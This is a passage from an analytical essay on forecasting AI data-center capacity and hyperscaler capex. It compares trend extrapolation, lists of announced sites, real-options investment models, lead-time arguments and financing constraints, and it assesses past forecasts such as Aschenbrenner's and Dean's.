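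This was decent evidence about 2027 but weaker evidence about late 2028. A company could still announce a site in 2026 and open part of it two years later, or connect several smaller sites for one training run. Treating 7 GW as a limit also assumed that OpenAI would add little to its plans. Epoch AI's later projection suggests a smaller shortfall, but it measures the computing capacity of a whole site, and a company may not use all of that for one training run.

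### How much silence should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the absence of an announcement should matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some company will open a 5 GW campus by a certain date, then searches and finds no sign of one. Let *u* be the probability that a real project would still be unannounced at this point. If there is no project, assume that there is certainly no announcement. Then:

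Probability of the project, given silence = 0.6*u* ÷ (0.6*u* + 0.4)

If *u* is 20%, this is 0.12 ÷ 0.52, or about 23%. If *u* is 70%, it is 0.42 ÷ 0.82, or about 51%.

| Chance that a real project would still be unannounced | Probability after finding nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 95% | 59% |

A search that finds no project can nearly rule out one due next year but barely change the odds of one due in five years. Forecasters who treat "no known project" as "no project" in effect set *u* to zero at every forecast horizon.

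Speculative announcements make silence even weaker evidence. Suppose that when no company will build the campus, there is still a 30% chance that somebody announces one, so the probability of silence is 70%. With *u* at 20%, the probability of a real project after silence is then 30% rather than 23%. With *u* at 70%, silence is equally likely with or without a real project, and the forecaster should stay at 60%.

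The best way to estimate *u* is to take sites that have already opened and check when the first evidence of each appeared. The earliest entry for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's series dates from February 2025, about 16 months before the site was due to take the record. A forecaster listing possible record-holders for mid-2026 two years in advance would probably have missed it. Hyperion first appears about three years before its projected record, but sites that haven't opened are a biased sample because the list includes only those already found.

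Past lists can also help estimate total capacity. If lists made two years ahead have usually contained 40% of the capacity that later opened, and today's list has 10 GW that sponsors will probably build, the forecast is 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25 GW. The method becomes unreliable at longer horizons. If lists made five years ahead have contained only 5%, each gigawatt on the list adds 20 GW to the forecast, and one developer's decision to announce a campus early could shift the total more than any real change in investment.

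## Extrapolating the trend in spending and compute

If a list of known projects contains only 5% of what will eventually open, a forecaster may do better to ignore it and extrapolate past growth in total spending or compute. This forecast doesn't collapse when the list runs out, but it can still be badly wrong because growth can speed up, slow down or stop. The forecaster therefore needs an error range as well as a central figure.

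### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out such a range for technology costs, such as the prices of solar panels and computer memory. They assume that the logarithm of a cost follows a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The drift, μ, is the average yearly step, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Logarithms turn steady percentage growth into equal steps. For example, a step of 0.35 multiplies the cost by e^0.35, or about 1.42.

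A forecast τ years ahead starts from the latest figure and adds the average past step τ times. This assumes a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. A common alternative is to fit a straight line through all the past logarithms, which treats an unusually high year as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

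If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past growth rates, then:

Variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds *K*² to the variance. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. The average of *m* past growth rates has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and its error repeats every year, so it adds τ²*K*²/*m* to the variance after τ years. With six past growth rates, this second term makes up a quarter of the variance two years ahead and half of it six years ahead. With 30 growth rates, those shares would fall to 6% and 17%.

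Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from points in the past, up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only the five most recent yearly changes at that point. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation between years, the predicted errors matched the actual ones.

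The data included technologies whose trends had changed abruptly, so the tested ranges allow for some changes of that kind. But Farmer and Lafond had excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, which probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. They also tested costs rather than spending. A cost can fall for decades without reaching a limit, but capex can keep rising only while someone can pay for it.

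Expert judgment isn't necessarily better than extrapolation. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods side by side.

### Projecting hyperscaler capex

The asset manager Vanguard has published hyperscalers' combined capex since 2020. Its chart labels the 2026 figure as actual, but that figure is an estimate because the year isn't over.

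| Year | Capex, $ billion | Growth | Log growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 97 | | |
| 2021 | 131 | 35% | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 159 | 21% | 0.19 |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | −0.03 |
| 2024 | 241 | 56% | 0.45 |
| 2025 | 416 | 73% | 0.55 |
| 2026 | 777 (estimate) | 87% | 0.62 |

The six log growth rates have a mean of 0.347 and a standard deviation of 0.243. The central projection for 2028 is therefore 777 × e^(2 × 0.347), or about $1,555 billion. The standard error is 0.243 × √(2 + 4/6), or 0.397.

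For an 80% range, the forecaster multiplies and divides the central figure by e^(1.28 × 0.397), or 1.66, which gives $0.93 trillion to $2.59 trillion. This range is slightly too narrow because it treats *K* as known, when *K* is estimated from six numbers. Student's *t* distribution corrects for this by giving extreme outcomes more weight, which replaces 1.28 with 1.48.

| Year | Central projection | 80% range, *K* known | 80% range, *K* estimated |
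| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $1.10 trillion | $0.78–1.54 trillion | $0.75–1.62 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.55 trillion | $0.93–2.59 trillion | $0.86–2.80 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.11 trillion | $1.39–6.96 trillion | $1.23–7.86 trillion |

The analysts' consensus estimate in Vanguard's chart is also about $1.1 trillion for 2027, but it then stays almost flat through 2030.

By contrast, a straight line fitted to the same logarithms gives $573 billion for 2026, well below the estimate, and rises to $789 billion in 2027 and $1.09 trillion in 2028. A forecaster who used it would predict almost no growth next year because spending had recently grown faster than the line.

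The random walk gives a 12% chance that capex will be lower in 2027 than in 2026, and only about a 2% chance that it will fall by 31% or more. A 31% fall is roughly what the Federal Reserve staff's model implies for US data centers if sponsors make no new plans.

### What six growth rates cannot show

Growth rose in each of the last three years, from −3% to 87%. Under the random walk, this rise is due to chance and expected growth returns to 41% a year, but the drift itself could have risen. The correlation between one year's log growth and the next is about 0.35 in this series, with a standard error of about 0.4, which is consistent with both no correlation and the strong correlation that Farmer and Lafond found. Their allowance for correlation widens the 80% range for 2028 to roughly $0.8–3.1 trillion, which just about includes the result of two years without growth.

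The choice of starting year matters almost as much. The figures in between cancel out when the yearly changes are averaged, so the drift depends only on the first and last figures. Starting in 2023, when capex dipped, gives log growth of 0.54 a year and a projection of $2.3 trillion for 2028 rather than $1.55 trillion. The last figure affects both the drift and the level from which the projection starts. If capex in 2026 comes in 10% below the estimate, the projection for 2028 falls by 13%.

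The spread is uncertain too. With six observations, a 95% confidence interval for *K* runs from about 0.15 to 0.60. The record contains one small dip and no real downturn, so it provides almost no evidence of how far spending would fall in a downturn.

The method would have done poorly on this series three years ago. A forecaster who had only the figures for 2020 to 2023 would have projected $245 billion for 2026, with an 80% range of $112 billion to $535 billion. The actual figure will be about $777 billion. Extrapolation can underestimate growth because it only projects past growth forward.

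The formula also has no upper limit. Its central projections for 2027 to 2031 add up to about $12 trillion, while Goldman Sachs cites market estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion for all AI investment over five years. Past growth rates don't show whether companies could finance the larger sum.

Because capex excludes many leases, its growth can also slow while construction continues at the same pace, if companies switch from owning to renting.

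### How AI forecasts based on trends have fared

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that world AI investment would rise from about $150 billion that year to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030 (*Situational Awareness*, section IIIa, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster"). He guessed that investment would roughly double every year, more slowly than the largest training clusters, which were growing about threefold a year. He considered whether revenue, power and chip production could support this growth and concluded that they could.

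His figure for 2026 was about right or too low. If two thirds of the hyperscalers' $777 billion is for AI, that alone is about $520 billion, and other companies are investing too. He was closer on the largest cluster, which he expected to have about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in 2026. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power in late November.

These successes are weaker evidence for his later figures. He projects that by 2030 AI will use as much electricity as the United States produced when he wrote. His $8 trillion figure for that year is slightly above the top of the 80% range for hyperscaler capex, though it covers more companies.

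*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the cost and power of the single largest system. Its hardware cost had grown 1.9-fold a year, reaching $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025, and its power had doubled each year to about 300 MW. If these trends continue, the largest system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. The same power trend gives about 950 MW for late November 2026, almost exactly what Colossus 2 had. The paper predicts that power will be the hardest requirement to meet, since no existing industrial facility uses 9 GW, and suggests that companies may spread a training run over several sites.

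*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, relies more on supply limits. Dean expected chip efficiency to grow 1.35-fold and chip production 1.65-fold each year. Multiplying the two gives about 2.2, close to his forecast of 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI compute. He expected the stock to rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, when the world would be spending $1 trillion a year on AI data centers.

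Growth in 2025 was faster than that. In Dean's table, the stock of compute grew about 2.1-fold during the year, and the output of new chips, measured by performance, grew 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled and that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold.

This may be partly because Dean stayed close to suppliers' published plans. The chipmaker TSMC planned to expand advanced packaging, which connects chips to their memory, by 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double its capacity, but then lowered the estimate to 1.65-fold to allow for harder manufacturing, which brought it close to TSMC's plan. Suppliers can raise their plans just as hyperscalers can, so a forecast based on supply limits can have the same bias as one based on a list of data centers.

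Overall progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted, although compute did not fall behind. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measures it could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the same report, the group says it expects growth in training compute to slow.

### Europe 2031's mix of trends and announced sites

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, combines both methods. For the world total, it starts from the AI Futures Project's earlier projection of 435 GW by 2030 but assumes slower growth. It projects that yearly growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. This would take the total from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031.

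That starting point is twice the 15 GW that Dean had forecast for 2025, although the two may define AI capacity differently. The 2.2-fold growth rate is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that compute tripled, because the computation AI supercomputers deliver per watt has grown about 1.34-fold each year, and 3 divided by 1.34 is 2.2.

To check that its forecast is physically possible, Europe 2031 estimates how many chips lithography machines could make. About 700 machines could in theory produce enough chips for 780–870 GW between 2026 and 2031, so half of them could supply 390–430 GW. The forecast is therefore physically possible, but this check doesn't establish whether anyone will pay for that much capacity.

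The forecast estimates Europe's share of world compute from a database of existing and announced sites, assuming that developers will build most of them. Europe is projected to have about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and 21 GW in 2031. Its share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls to slightly above 5%.

Some of that fall probably comes from mixing the methods. The world total includes unannounced projects, while the European total does not, and the European list includes fewer sites after 2028. To keep an 8% share in 2031, Europe would need about 30 GW, only 9 GW more than developers have already announced. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some announced sites will fail and that others are not yet public, and argues that the two biases partly cancel out. That may be true in 2028, but the missing projects should matter more by 2031.

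In the forecast, non-European countries other than the United States and China have about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade, or roughly 40 GW of the 2031 total. The large announcements listed for six of these countries add up to only 24 GW. Smaller sites could supply some of the difference, but the forecast seems to include unannounced projects in these countries and not in Europe.

### When growth in electricity demand stopped

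Extrapolation can also overestimate growth, as US electricity forecasts did in the 1970s. Demand had grown by about 7% a year for years, doubling every decade, and utilities planned for this to continue. Then the oil shock of 1973 raised fuel costs, electricity prices rose after decades of decline, and the economy slowed. US power plants generated about 1,860 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 1973. At the old growth rate, they would have generated about 3,700 TWh in 1983, but they generated only about 2,310 TWh.

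The random walk would not have predicted the shortfall. Growth had been so steady that a standard deviation of 2 percentage points would have been a generous estimate. With 13 years of data, that gives an 80% range of about 3,300 to 4,150 TWh for 1983. Actual generation was 30% below the bottom of that range. The formula allows for shocks around a constant drift and for error in estimating it, but here the drift itself changed. The range was narrow because past growth had been steady, which did not make a change in drift any less likely.

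Utilities lowered their demand forecasts year after year, but for a long time the forecasts were still too high. On a chart, successive ten-year forecasts fan out above actual demand. The chart became known as the "NERC fan", after the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry body that compiled the forecasts. Hoekstra's solar chart shows the opposite error. The mistake was expensive because power plants took so long to build. Utilities had ordered plants for demand that never came, and they later canceled dozens of nuclear reactors.

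### The compute trend that looked unaffordable

Forecasters have also been too quick to conclude that growth must end. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) examined a 2018 finding by OpenAI researchers that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, more than an elevenfold increase each year.

They priced this compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for one petaFLOPS-day, which is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. The trend implied that a model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. By May 2023, the largest model would cost $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By June 2026, it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

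Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the projected cost of training would reach US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later. The supply of chips would also limit the trend. By the end of 2025, training one model would take every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. If Lohn and Musser had underestimated the number of chips tenfold, that date would move by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have done so. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with the 20,000 projected by the trend.

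Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* uses a broader set of models than the 3.4-month estimate and finds that compute doubled every six months in the deep learning era. Over four years, doubling every six months multiplies compute by 256, while doubling every 3.4 months would multiply it by about 18,000.

But spending on compute kept growing rapidly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of compute for the largest training runs has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Hyperscaler capex rose almost fivefold between 2022 and 2026. Lohn and Musser had described $2 billion for a single training run as a very high price that a nation-state could afford. By March 2025, xAI, a private company, had a supercomputer with $7 billion of hardware, although it could use the hardware for many training runs.

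Lohn and Musser wrote that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly. They concluded more broadly that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on large increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. A forecaster who concluded from this that the AI investment boom was nearly over would have failed to predict most of it.

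Lohn and Musser could show that elevenfold growth a year had to end, but not what would replace it. They thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train. If costs rise 2.4-fold a year from that figure, a single training run will not cost as much as US GDP until the late 2030s. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, but the limit that seemed four years away in 2022 would not have ruled out rapid growth for the rest of the 2020s.

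## Modelling the decision to invest

A spending trend can't show when growth will slow, because it leaves out the investors who must keep paying for that growth. Another kind of forecast models their decision, based on the return they expect and how long they must wait to learn whether the last round of building paid off.

### Building in stages

Suppose a company can build an AI campus for $100 billion. There is a 40% chance that demand will be strong and the campus will be worth $180 billion. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Building it all at once loses $28 billion on average (0.4 × 180 − 100).

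Now suppose the company can spend $10 billion on a first building and see whether customers come before deciding whether to spend the other $90 billion. It continues only if demand is strong, so its average gain is 0.4 × (180 − 90) − 10, or $26 billion. The first building is worth its cost because of what the company learns from it. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, credit this point to an earlier model by Roberts and Weitzman, in which it can make sense for a firm to start a project that looks likely to lose money overall.

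This company's expected spending is $46 billion, although it will spend either $10 billion or $100 billion. Staging makes the company more willing to start, but it won't spend the other $90 billion until the first building has been open long enough to show how strong demand is.

### Why a profitable investment may have to wait

Companies sometimes do better by waiting to invest, even when a project looks profitable today. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

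With a discount rate of 10%, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, a gain of $850. Multiplying that gain by the 50% chance of a price rise and discounting it by a year gives $386. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year of revenue.

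The firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, so its expected value must be at least 1.7 times its cost. Less uncertainty would change this decision, because if the price could move only to $120 or $80, the firm would want to build in either case and waiting would be worth just $273. Greater uncertainty can therefore reduce investment even if average expected demand stays the same.

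Economists disagree about the effect of long construction times on this result. Majd and Pindyck found that long construction times make uncertainty deter investment more. In their example, a firm still has $5 million to spend on a project and can spend at most $1 million a year. It should continue only if the finished project would be worth at least $9.49 million today. Part of the difference between $5 million and $9.49 million makes up for earnings lost during construction, but even after allowing for those, the project must be worth almost 50% more than it costs.

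Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, got nearly the opposite result for a firm like an electric utility, which has to meet growing demand and pays a penalty for shortages. More uncertainty delayed investment when a plant took one year to build, but with an eight-year build, uncertainty hardly mattered and sometimes led the firm to build slightly earlier. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, also found that long lags can reverse the usual effect. A firm that waits for demand to appear may be short of capacity for as long as the plant takes to build.

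Cloud companies currently look more like the utility. The firm in Majd and Pindyck's model can pause construction for free and loses only the earnings it would have made by opening sooner, while a cloud company without spare capacity may also lose customers to a rival. Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). If capacity became plentiful, cloud companies would lose much less by waiting, and Majd and Pindyck's model would fit better.

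*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005) shows that when two firms compete and the first to invest has an advantage, more uncertainty can make them invest sooner.

However, competition combined with long delays can also cause pauses in investment. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a race in which investors learn the result of an experiment only after a lag. If the lag is long, new investors worry that someone who started earlier has already won, so investment stops until that risk has fallen. The pauses disappear when the lag is short. The model assumes that the first success ends the race, which poorly describes a market where several AI companies sell similar products. The result would matter more for AI if investors came to expect a single winner.

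### The lead-time argument

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI used staged investment to predict that growth in AI compute would soon slow. They argued that the returns on a thousandfold increase are too uncertain for investors to fund it all at once, so investors will fund smaller increases and check the results each time. They also argued that the wait for results will grow, because larger projects take longer.

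Edelman and Ho measure the lead time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, and estimate how this lead time grows with how much an AI company has invested in compute.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
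| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. By one estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, the forecast is around 2035.

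A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Suppose OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at each step and waits for the results before ordering the next. The first step takes a year. Each step adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so the second takes 1.3 years and the third 1.7. Starting from $15 billion in mid-2025, OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in late 2034.

The delay is much shorter if OpenAI keeps placing orders at the old pace while earlier ones are still under construction. The trillion-dollar order then arrives about 1.8 years later than the trend implies, because its lead time is about 1.8 years longer than that of the $15 billion order.

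| How the company orders | Reaches $1 trillion | Yearly growth near the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead times stay the same | Late 2030 | 2.2-fold |
| Lead times lengthen, but orders overlap | 2032 | 1.8-fold |
| Lead times lengthen, and each order waits for the last one's results | Late 2034 | 1.3-fold |

When orders overlap, growth slows only while lead times are getting longer, and then returns to 2.2-fold a year. A company that expects longer lead times could avoid this slowdown by ordering earlier, but it would have to predict demand further ahead.

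AI companies seem to be ordering before they see results. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments in a securities filing, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 11 times its annual revenue at October's pace, and about half of the spending falls after 2030. Hyperscaler spending has not slowed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). If these companies were waiting for results between orders, their spending growth should have started to slow.

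The last row of the lead-time table is also open to question. Going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds two years or more because the world would need new chip factories. But chip manufacturers decide when to build them, and they can start before any one AI company places its order.

However, the table may understate lead times when many companies build at once. Large transformers now take up to four years to obtain, about twice as long as in 2021, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026). Utilities could shorten the wait by upgrading the grid before data centers need it, but they would be left with unused equipment if developers dropped their plans.

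Edelman and Ho give several reasons why the slowdown could be smaller than they expect. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. Better benchmarks might also let investors judge an AI model's economic value before companies deploy it.

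They also say that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, although they compare this with eight months rather than their main estimate of about a year. Even if investors waited for the results of each order before placing the next, this smaller increase would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to early 2032. They remain confident that lead times will slow growth, but the five-year delay depends on both a large increase in lead times and investors waiting for results.

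The timeline in one of their examples already looks too slow. They expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but according to Epoch AI's later data, it will become the world's largest AI data center in January 2028. The two dates may refer to different phases of the campus.

### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI has also built an economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), that calculates how much the world should invest in AI given the expected returns. In the model, investment buys chips and funds research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The extra compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises economic output and leaves more to invest.

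An imaginary "social planner" makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to maximise the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

With its default settings, GATE has the planner invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point even a year sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

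This is about 60 times what the hyperscalers spent that year, and the world could not have spent it usefully. Half of the $25 trillion would buy more than 400 million H100 chips at about $30,000 each, but TSMC made only 1–2 million in 2024. GATE makes compute more expensive when the world tries to expand it quickly, but not by enough to deter the planner. It also doesn't explicitly include most of the waits in Edelman and Ho's table.

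The planner also differs from real investors. It receives all the benefits of AI, while a company receives only what its customers pay. It has no competitors and doesn't need to persuade a lender. In the default version, it knows in advance how much compute full automation will take.

An optional setting relaxes that last assumption by giving the planner several possible relationships between compute and automation. These look identical at first, but in all except one, automation stops before AI can do every task. As compute grows, the planner rules out any relationship that doesn't fit what has happened.

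Potlogea and Ho assumed a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. Together, these assumptions reduced the planner's investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still about $16 trillion.

Even in its uncertainty setting, GATE cannot produce a forecast in which investors build a stage, see poor results and stop. The planner may fear poor results, but they never occur because AI always reaches full automation in the relationship that turns out to be true.

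Potlogea and Ho don't take GATE's numbers literally. They consider its default prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they say they can't identify the main reason its investment figure is so far from reality. They still see that figure as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They may be right, but a forecaster needs to know what investors will do, and GATE leaves out most of what holds investors back.

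### Whether the money will last

The forecaster who expected the largest training systems of 2027–2028 to reach only about 2 GW also argued that spending cannot keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

The largest training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the one at Stargate's Abilene campus was expected to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs kept growing at that rate, about 2.35-fold a year, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The forecaster considered $140 billion just about plausible and $770 billion out of reach without much more capable AI.

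Compute would keep growing after spending leveled off, but only about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which the compute a dollar buys increases. The compute of the largest systems had been growing about 3.5-fold a year. By these estimates, it would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. The forecaster later moved this date to about 2045 to allow for some further growth in spending.

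Revenue in 2026 has been strong enough to weaken this argument. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that the combined revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November. The combined run rate has therefore grown about fivefold in 11 months.

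The 2028 system now looks affordable, since its $140 billion cost is well below the $220 billion that Amazon alone expects to spend on capex in 2026. The 2030 system still looks unaffordable. If its $770 billion of equipment lasted five years, it would lose about $154 billion in value each year. That is slightly more than both AI companies' combined run rate, and it doesn't include power or staff.

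Anthropic's commitments also depend on further growth. It expects $451.6 billion of them to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue run rate. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that its growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*.

The hyperscalers are running short of their own cash. The research firm Arete estimates that capex will consume nearly all of their operating cash flow in 2026, according to Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026). S&P Global Ratings expects six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027. It forecasts that their combined operating cash flow will not cover their capex in 2026 or 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to a Chinese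 news report (界面新闻, *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元*, 2026). Companies have begun to raise money elsewhere. Meta, for example, is selling $35 billion of stock.

Outside funding can cover the gap between capex and operating cash flow for a while, but the gap grows quickly. Suppose a company's operating cash flow and capex are both $100 billion. If cash flow grows by 30% a year and capex by 84%, the company needs $54 billion from outside in the first year and $170 billion, half of its capex, in the second.

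Longer lead times add to the problem because companies pay for much of a data center before it earns anything. If a company's spending doubles every year and its projects take two years to produce revenue, the projects that start earning today cost a quarter as much as those it is paying for now.

Spending growth will therefore probably slow toward the growth rate of cash flow within a few years, which fits the forecaster's date of about 2029. Compute purchases would still grow, however. If spending grew by 30% a year and compute per dollar by 40%, they would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

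### What return the spending needs

Investors who have the money may still hold back if they expect poor returns. *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (Shipp and Beale, 2026) models a cloud business that is an average of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's. It estimates that this business's capex will equal 104% of its revenue in 2026. The paper compares four scenarios by return on invested capital, which is yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the money tied up in the business.

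The last column below is calculated from their figures for revenue growth and capex as a share of revenue, assuming 2026 is the same in every scenario.

| Scenario | Yearly revenue growth, 2025–2030 | Return in 2030 | Capex in 2030 compared with 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts' consensus | 34% | 17.1% | About 50% higher |
| Consensus demand, greater efficiency | 34% | 22.9% | About 5% higher |
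| Demand disappoints, companies cut back | 22% | 8.7% | About 13% lower |
| Demand weakens, costs already committed | 18% | 4.7% | At least 22% higher |

Returns can fall by half even if revenue grows by 22% a year, because the companies will already have paid for equipment they expected to use more fully. In the worst scenario, the return is below what investors would normally require, yet capex is higher than in 2026 because the companies can't easily get out of their commitments. Weak demand may therefore take years to reduce spending.

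The most profitable scenario, with a 22.9% return, has almost no growth in capex after 2026. If companies were free to choose, a return that high would encourage them to build more. Shipp and Beale set the path of capex themselves rather than deriving it from returns, which is reasonable for valuing a company. But a forecaster who used that path would be assuming that capex almost stops growing when investors have the most reason to expand it.

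### Signs that should change the forecast

A forecaster can check these arguments as new evidence arrives. The revenue thresholds below come from Shipp and Beale's consensus scenario and their milder downside scenario.

| What to watch | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud revenue growth in 2027 | About 35% or more | 25% or less |
| Timing of orders | Companies order the next campus before the last one opens | Companies wait for the last campus to fill |
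| Delivery times for large transformers | Well below four years | Longer than four years |
| Outside funding | Terms stay similar as companies borrow more | Lenders charge much more, or stock sales fail |
| AI companies' commitments | They take capacity on schedule | They ask to delay or renegotiate |
| Rental prices of older chips | Prices hold up | Prices fall faster than owners repay their loans |

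The timing of orders is the best test of the lead-time argument. If companies start waiting for results before ordering again, a forecaster should move from 1.8-fold growth, which assumes overlapping orders, toward 1.3-fold growth, which assumes that companies wait.

Chip prices matter because lenders may have assumed that the equipment would stay useful longer than it does. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares this risk to that of the telecom networks of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful but often had the wrong financing and timing. If older chips lose value sooner than expected, their owners will find it harder to borrow for the next data center, even if demand for AI is still growing.

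Some signs are ambiguous. Meta's stock sale could mean that investors are still eager to fund AI, or that Meta can no longer pay for its plans itself. The sale price and how Meta uses the money would be more informative than the sale alone.

The reason for a cut in capex can matter more than its size. In October 2026, Microsoft reduced its expected spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies delivered capacity late. Microsoft will probably spend much of that money in 2027 instead, so the 2027 forecast should rise slightly. If Microsoft had cut the same amount because its existing data centers were half empty, the 2027 forecast should have fallen, probably by much more than $5 billion.

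## Checking past AI spending forecasts for bias

A series of revisions is more useful for detecting bias than a single one, such as Microsoft's $5 billion cut, which is little evidence on its own. If forecasters keep raising their estimates for the same year, and companies still spend more than the final estimate, the forecasters are probably leaving something out. Analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler capex have followed this pattern since 2024. OpenAI has also repeatedly raised its plans for compute, although its forecasts of how much cash it will use have been too high at some times and too low at others.

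### The vintage test

To test for bias, a forecaster collects the successive forecasts of one year's spending in order of publication and calculates a realisation ratio for each, as with the Australian surveys. They then repeat this for other years and check whether the errors are in the same direction. Ratios of 1.3, 1.3 and 1.5 would suggest that the forecasts are too low, whereas a mix such as 1.3, 0.8 and 1.1 would suggest that spending is hard to predict.

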